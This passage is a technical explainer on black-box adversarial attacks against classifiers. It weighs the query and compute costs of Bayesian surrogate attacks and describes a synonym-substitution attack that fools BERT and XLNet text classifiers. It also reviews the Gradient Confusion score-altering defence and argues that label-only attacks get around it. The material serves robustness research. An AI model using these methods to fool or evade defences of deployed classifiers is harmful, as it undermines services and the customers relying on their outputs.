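No image classifier takes 47 seconds to process a query, so on that slow computer the ImageNet attack is not worth running if only time matters. With 100 times the computing speed, the break-even query time against GenAttack drops to about half a second, which is plausible for a remote service. On MNIST, AutoZOOM needed slightly fewer queries than the surrogate, so the break-even time is negative and the surrogate can't save time, however slow the queries are.

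The choice of baseline therefore matters as much as the speed of the computer. Ru and colleagues did not test Square Attack, and if it needed fewer queries than GenAttack on the same targets, every limit calculated against GenAttack would shrink.

### What a query is worth

At Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand predictions, the 2,726 extra queries that GenAttack needed on ImageNet would have cost about $6.50 per image. If computing costs $1 an hour, a figure chosen for illustration, the surrogate's 36 hours on the slow machine cost $36 to save that $6.50. A machine 100 times faster at the same hourly price would cost 36 cents. Avoiding AutoZOOM's 17,466 extra queries would save about $42, slightly more than the slow machine's $36. If a service charged $1 per thousand predictions, these savings on queries would fall by more than half.

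Rate limits favour the surrogate attack more strongly, because its computing can run while the attacker waits to send the next query. If a service accepts one image per minute, the surrogate attack takes 33 hours on ImageNet and GenAttack takes 79. Any computing that fits within the minute adds no time to the attack.

The risk of detection is harder to quantify, but it can outweigh everything else. If each query carried a 0.1% chance of exposing the attacker, an attack would go unnoticed less than 1% of the time with 4,711 queries, 14% with 1,985 and 82% with 200. An attacker facing those odds would probably accept far more computing time to make fewer queries.

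A defender could also look for near-copies of the same picture. Every query in these attacks is the original image plus a change of at most $\epsilon$, so queries chosen with a surrogate look much like those of any other attack. The surrogate's only advantage against this defense is that the attack may need fewer queries. If the service blocks an account after 50 near-copies, the attacker's budget is 50, and the best attack is the one that fools the most images within that budget.

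### Sharing batches

An attacker who has a copy of the network, or a researcher testing one, can run a hundred images through it at once in little more time than a single image takes. Random patterns can be tested in such batches because no pattern depends on the result of another. Square Attack must wait for each result before its next step on the same image, but it can work on a hundred images in parallel.

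A surrogate attack can also run on 100 images in parallel, but the computer then has to fit 100 surrogates, so batching lowers $c$ far more than $s$. If a batch of 100 images took as long as a single image, GRAPE's computing on MNIST would go from taking 16 times as long as a query to about 1,600 times as long, unless the graphics card could also fit the surrogates in batches.

The attacker can also use a single surrogate fit to choose several queries for the same image. Taking the highest-scoring candidates doesn't work well because they tend to be nearly identical. In the one-variable example, the best candidates were $\delta=1$ and $\delta=0.9$. Once the attacker has decided to query 1, the standard deviation at 0.9 falls from 0.44 to 0.06, so querying 0.9 as well would add little information.

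Lee and colleagues choose four queries per round. They take the 100 candidates with the highest expected improvement, start with the best, and repeatedly add the one that most increases the determinant of the batch's covariance matrix, which is the candidate that is still most uncertain given those already in the batch. The restriction to 100 candidates matters because choosing by uncertainty alone would favour candidates with little chance of improvement. In the example, it would choose $\delta=-1$, where the predicted value is −1.15.

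Lee and colleagues compared batches of four queries with single queries on two sets of short texts, news items and film reviews, and two target classifiers. In three of the four tests, batching let the attacker fit the surrogate a quarter as often with little change in the success rate or query count. In the fourth, it raised the success rate from 73.5% to 83.2% and cut the average number of queries from 127 to 86. Batches did better than single queries in both tests on news items, which the researchers call surprising. Batches might be expected to do worse, because the attack chooses all four queries before it sees any of their results.

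### Fitting the surrogate to less data

Ru and colleagues suggest sparse Gaussian processes as future work. These summarize the $n$ past queries with $m$ representative points, which reduces the main computation from about $n^3/3$ operations to about $nm^2$. With 2,000 queries and 100 points, that is 20 million operations instead of 2.7 billion. Suwandi and Yin caution that sparse updates add an approximation error, and that nobody has worked out how it would affect a method like theirs.

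Lee and colleagues' attack on text replaces words with near-synonyms until the classifier's output changes. It similarly saves computing time by dividing the problem and keeping the surrogate small.

1. **Blocks.** It divides the text into blocks of 40 words and changes one block at a time, starting with the block whose deletion changes the score most.
2. **Relevant history.** When it works on a block, it uses only the answers from earlier work on that block. The block's words stayed the same while the attack was changing other blocks, so those answers carry no information about changing them.
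3. **Subsampling.** If a block still has too much history, the attack picks one past text at random, then repeatedly adds the text that differs in the most words from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen.
4. **Short refits.** It updates the settings with three gradient steps from the previous values instead of trying thousands of settings.

The query budget for a block equals the number of alternative words in it. A block of 40 words with five alternatives each gets 200 queries, so while the attack works on that block, the surrogate holds at most about 400 data points (200 from the history and 200 new ones). One factorization then takes at most about 21 million operations, however many queries the attack has already made. One pass through a 641-word review could use about 3,200 queries, and an ordinary surrogate would by then need 11 billion operations per factorization. Lee and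 colleagues' attack fits a surrogate to that many data points only between passes, when it uses the saved histories of all the blocks to decide which block to change first in the next pass.

The short refits may save even more computing time. A gradient step takes about as long as three factorizations, so three steps take about as long as nine, while Ru and colleagues' grid requires 5,000.

On 500 film reviews, the Bayesian attack fooled a BERT classifier (a widely used language model) 99.6% of the time, using 449 queries on average. PWWS, a greedy method that ranks the words once and replaces them in that order, succeeded 97.6% of the time and averaged 1,672 queries. Lee and colleagues also timed both methods on restaurant reviews against XLNet-large, a bigger language model, and the Bayesian attack consistently found adversarial texts sooner. Here the surrogate saves more time than it uses,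 because the target is slow and the surrogate is small for most of the attack.

An image attack could treat blocks of grid cells the same way. Under the linear approximation, the gains from separate blocks add up, so searching them one at a time would lose nothing in principle. Lee and colleagues tested the method only on text and proteins.

### Defences that alter the scores

All of this assumes that the classifier returns its true scores. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, propose a defence that changes the classifier's probabilities but keeps its predicted label. For each image, it computes how the scores respond to the pixels, then chooses new probabilities that make the attacker's estimated gradient point as far as possible from the true one. It limits the total change in the probabilities to 0.5 and rescales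 them to add up to 1. If a different class then has the highest probability, it swaps that class's probability with that of the original top class. The defence adds about 15% to the classifier's running time.

They tested it with 1,000 queries per image, against the strongest l-infinity attacks and alongside several earlier defences. The table gives the attacks' success rates on a CIFAR-10 classifier at a limit of 0.05.

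| Defence | Square Attack | Bandits | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Random noise on the picture | 80.5% | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Random noise on the scores | 64.1% | 47.7% | 38.8% |
| Random scaling of the scores | 47.3% | 25.1% | 21.1% |
| AAA, which makes the attacker's objective rise and fall in waves | 43.4% | 38.1% | 32.1% |
| Gradient Confusion | 30.7% | 28.1% | 14.5% |

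Gradient Confusion is less dominant on ImageNet. Against a vision transformer, Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images under Gradient Confusion and 26.7% under AAA. Gradient Confusion also distorts the scores more than its rivals. On ImageNet it changed the probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, above the nominal limit of 0.5, perhaps because the rescaling and the swap come after the limit is applied. That moves 0.29 of the probability from some classes to others, which is a lot for a customer who relies on the confidence figures.

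None of these tests included an attack with a Gaussian process. The closest was BruSLe, which changes only a few pixels and uses a Bayesian rule to decide which ones. Its success rate fell from 79.8% to 38.6%.

A surrogate should handle random noise fairly well. The attacker can add a noise variance to the diagonal of $K$, so that the predictions average over neighbouring answers instead of passing through each one. Gradient Confusion always returns the same answer for the same picture, so there is no noise to average out. A surrogate would learn the distorted objective accurately and lead the attack in the wrong direction. Along the path of Square Attack on CIFAR-10, the false gradient was about 27 degrees from the true one. According to Javeri and colleagues' analysis, for small steps that error causes a random search to wrongly keep or reject about 15% of changes.

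They also tried two attacks meant to get around defences, one that averages ten outputs and one that reverses direction when progress stalls. Against the vision transformer, these succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images, less than the ordinary Square Attack's 33.8%, so they are a weak test of the defences.

An attacker would do better to ignore the scores. Gradient Confusion never changes the label, so a label-only attack should do as well against it as against an undefended classifier. The label-only Bayes attack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 67% of images within 1,000 queries at the same perturbation limit of 0.05. Under Gradient Confusion, Bandits fooled a ResNet-50 on 36% of images and SignHunter on 20%.
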